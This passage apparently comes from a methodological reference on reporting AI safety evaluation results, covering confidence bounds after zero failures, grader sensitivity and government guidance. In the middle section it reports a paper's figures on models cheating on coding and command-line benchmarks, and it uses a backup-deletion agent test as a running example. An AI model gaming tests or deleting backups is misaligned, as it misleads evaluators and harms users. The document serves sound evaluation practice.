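The phrase "safe at 95% confidence" omits the failure rate that the confidence refers to. After ten runs with no failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 26%, which hardly anyone would call safe. Readers may also take the phrase to mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, which no confidence interval can establish.

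The evaluator has to state the limit, and ideally who chose it and why. For example, a report could say, "We set a limit of 1% before the test. The model had 0 failures in 299 planned runs, so its failure rate is below the limit at 95% confidence (exact one-sided bound). A model that fails 1% of the time would pass this test 5% of the time." Whether 1% is low enough is a separate judgement. It may be for a chatbot that sometimes swears, but it almost certainly isn't for an agent with access to a hospital's records.

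### What published reports contain

Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which developers describe their models and found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a binary harm rate. That result is probably Claude 2's four flagged prompts out of 328, since Kaur describes both numbers as exact. Even there, readers can't tell how many responses were harmful, as the earlier discussion of trials showed. None of the nine documents reported how strongly results from the same prompt or template resembled each other.

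The finding deserves some caution. It takes up two sentences of a preprint by a single author, Kaur, who calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. Kaur doesn't say how many endpoints the nine documents contain, so the audit lacks a denominator. Three of the documents come from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The most recent is the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the review can't show whether developers' 2026 system cards are any better.

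The method in this reference also applies to Kaur's audit, in which none of the nine documents reported a measure of resemblance between results. Even if Kaur had drawn the nine at random from all such documents, the upper bound on the share that report one would be 28%. But Kaur chose well-known releases from four companies, so the bound doesn't apply to the rest of the industry.

Newer publications from outside the large developers vary in whether they give exact counts, sometimes within a single document. AISI gave exact counts only for its smaller experiment with GPT-6 Astra, so a reader can calculate an interval for those ten hand-picked scenarios but not for the three-model comparison that made the news.

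*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a paper by Scale AI researchers on benchmark cheating, is a better example. Its main figure shows the number of tasks and a 95% Wilson interval for each rate, and an appendix lists the counts. The paper describes its comparisons between models as only descriptive. It also explains that the denominator contains only tasks that a model passed. A model that stops cheating on a task often fails it instead, which removes the task from the denominator.

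On one coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 broke the rules on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73%), and the later Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36 (11%). On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 broke the rules on 24 (67%). The change in denominator therefore accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the 62-point drop.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on 10 of 78 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 0 of 68. The Wilson intervals are 7.1% to 22.0% and 0% to 5.3%. They don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though a difference in configuration could explain it.

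The paper's text, however, describes the rates for Anthropic's models on the same benchmark as rising with newer releases, from 1.49% for Opus 4.8 to 4.48% for Opus 5. The smallest whole numbers that fit these percentages are 1 and 3 tasks out of 67, which would give Wilson intervals of 0.3% to 8.0% and 1.5% to 12.4%. If both models passed the same 67 tasks, McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.50. Reporting the counts would have shown readers how little evidence this comparison adds, whereas percentages with two decimal places make it look like a measured trend.

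The same paper shows how hard it is to report a grader's sensitivity. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 of the agents' recorded runs as legitimate, unearned, or an outright violation. They agreed on 31, and the automatic judges matched their label on all 31. If those runs were a random sample, the judges' rate of agreement with the researchers would be at least 91% at 95% confidence.

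Sensitivity, unlike agreement, depends on how many of the 31 were violations, which the main text doesn't give. If there were ten, the lower limit on sensitivity would be only 74%. The check also leaves out the eight runs on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the hardest for an automatic judge.

### What governments ask evaluators to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers tests that a computer can run and score, and its final section is about analysing and reporting results. NIST took comments until 31 March. The international network's July guide still cited the draft.

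Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several passages of the draft. In those passages, NIST distinguishes two sources of variation: a model may answer the same item differently each time, and a different sample of items would give a different score. These correspond to the bounds of 1.0% and 3.0% in the rewritten statement. NIST also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for "factors such as prompt format". It advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider publishing item-level results next to the totals.

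The Princeton group supports these practices and also wants evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of each task and how severe the failures are. Its members tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and found that a model's average score is a poor guide to how consistently it behaves. Two models can have the same average even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. Severity matters because a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often makes harmless mistakes.

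An evaluator who observes no failures has no variation or severity to report, but the advice still applies to how she defines a failure. If she counts a deleted backup and a badly formatted file as the same kind of failure, a few formatting errors will hide that the model never deleted anything. If she defines failure too narrowly, she may report zero failures for a model that overwrote backups instead of deleting them.

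The international network that published the July guide has nine countries and the European Union as members, and its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its guide is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly tests of what a model can do. The guide explicitly excludes how to interpret results. It also excludes red-team tests, tests of agents, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guide therefore doesn't cover a report of zero deletions in the backup test, which is both an agent test and a propensity test.

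Some of the guide's advice still applies when an evaluator observes no failures, but she has to adapt it. The Network asks for a measure of uncertainty with each result and accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. The usual standard error is zero when there are no observed failures, so an evaluator could report "0% ± 0%" after ten runs and satisfy the wording without telling readers how uncertain the result is.

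The Network also recommends checking automatic judges against human labels on a representative sample. When failures are rare, such a sample contains too few to measure a judge's sensitivity, which is the share of failures it catches. If 1% of runs are failures, 200 labelled transcripts will include two on average. A judge that never flags anything would match the human labels on 99% of transcripts, and even a judge that catches both failures could have a sensitivity as low as 22%. The evaluator needs a separate collection of known failures to measure sensitivity and can use the representative sample mainly to estimate false alarms.

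*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in a series by members of the Network, goes further and proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. These limits match the Wilson interval, while the exact method would give 74% to 90%. The post doesn't name its method, a small omission that evaluators should avoid.

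The interval is a range for the model's true rate. ISED makes the common mistake of describing it as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the evaluation with different questions of the same kind. A second test of 100 questions would have its own random error, so its score would fall inside the first test's interval only about five times in six.

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what happened in the test, not a flaw in the method), external validity (the result holds in real use) and reproducibility.

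The requirements of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility cover much of the checklist for a result with zero observed failures. An evaluator can hardly demonstrate internal validity without reporting the grader's sensitivity and the rule for excluding runs, or external validity without naming the population. Another team would need the counts, the settings and the stopping rule to reproduce the result. The three requirements don't settle how much of this a signatory has to publish and how much it may show only to regulators.

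Official guidance is still being extended to other kinds of test, such as uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task. The Network left these studies out of its guide, but on 24 November 2026 NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February. "SI" is short for super intelligence. Uplift studies usually compare people who have the AI system with people who don't, so an evaluator will need methods for comparing two rates rather than a bound on a single rate.

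### Objections to reporting intervals

A table with 30 models and 20 harm categories would become unreadable with two interval limits in each of its 600 cells. The simplest solution is to report counts, since "0/96" is about as wide as "0.0%" and gives readers everything they need to calculate the interval. If every cell has the same number of trials, one note below the table can cover all the zeros. With 50 prompts per category, the note would be "0 means 0 of 50; exact one-sided 95% upper bound 5.8%." A chart with error bars also works, as in the Scale AI paper, which gives the exact counts in its appendix.

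A more serious objection is that intervals make a test look more precise than it is. If the grader misses half the failures, or the test scenarios are nothing like real use, the true rate may be far higher than a reported upper bound of 1.0%. A reader who sees only that bound may trust the test more than one who sees zero failures reported without an interval.

Problems with the grader and the scenarios are a good reason to report the other items on the checklist alongside the interval. Leaving out the interval fixes neither problem and also hides the sampling error. The bound is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If a test has too few runs to rule out a 10% failure rate even under perfect conditions, better graders and more realistic scenarios won't change that.

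The bound is harder to misread if the evaluator writes "at most 1.0% in tests of this kind, counting only sampling error" instead of "at most 1.0%", because readers can then see that it does not cover other kinds of tests or other sources of error. Two significant figures are enough. Reporting a bound of 0.9936% after 300 runs with no failures implies more precision than a safety test can justify.

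If an evaluator picked the scenarios by hand, never measured the grader's accuracy, and changed the prompts during the test, the 95% confidence level no longer has a clear meaning. She should then report the counts without a confidence interval, describe these problems, and call the result exploratory. A calculated bound would make the result look like stronger evidence than it is.

Some readers will find the bounds alarming. A newspaper might turn "0 of 300 runs; upper bound 1.0%" into "AI may delete your backups one time in a hundred". Developers also worry that a company that publishes an upper bound of 1.0% may look less safe than a rival that reports 0%, even if the rival ran only 20 trials.

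Careful wording deals with much of the first problem. The evaluator can state the observed result first, then explain the bound in terms of the test: "The model never deleted a backup in 300 runs. A model that fails more than 1% of the time would probably have failed at least once in a test of this size, but one that fails once in 1,000 runs would usually pass." The chance that a model with the lower failure rate passes all 300 runs is 74%.

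The bound from ten runs with no failures may rightly worry readers, because ten runs are very few. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting, and asks NIST to acknowledge that many of the people who use the results aren't technical. An insurer who prices a policy on a bare zero will set the price too low, and a plain sentence explaining the bound would help more than leaving it out.

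The competitive problem is harder because one developer can't solve it by writing more clearly. If every company reports its counts, one with no failures in 20 trials has an upper bound of 13.9% and one with no failures in 300 trials has an upper bound of 1.0%, so the more thorough tester looks better. This works only if a regulator, a standards body or customers insist on a common format. ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more and points to one by the NIST centre that wrote the draft guidance. It also warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming.

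Developers may also gain more from full reporting than they think. A result of zero failures on 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of more than ten, a claim Kaur considers "stronger than anything current system cards assert". Reporting only that no failures occurred can therefore understate the evidence about a common kind of harm. For a kind of harm with a rate near 0.01%, it overstates the evidence, because the 520 prompts support only an upper bound of 1 in 174 on the failure rate.

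Evaluators sometimes have good reason to withhold details. Publishing the prompts from a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a public test set may end up in the training data of later models. ISED therefore recommends giving sensitive details only to trusted bodies, or to the developer who has to fix the problem. An evaluator who has to withhold every scenario can still publish the number of runs, the number of failures, the interval method and the stopping rule, because these don't reveal any prompts.
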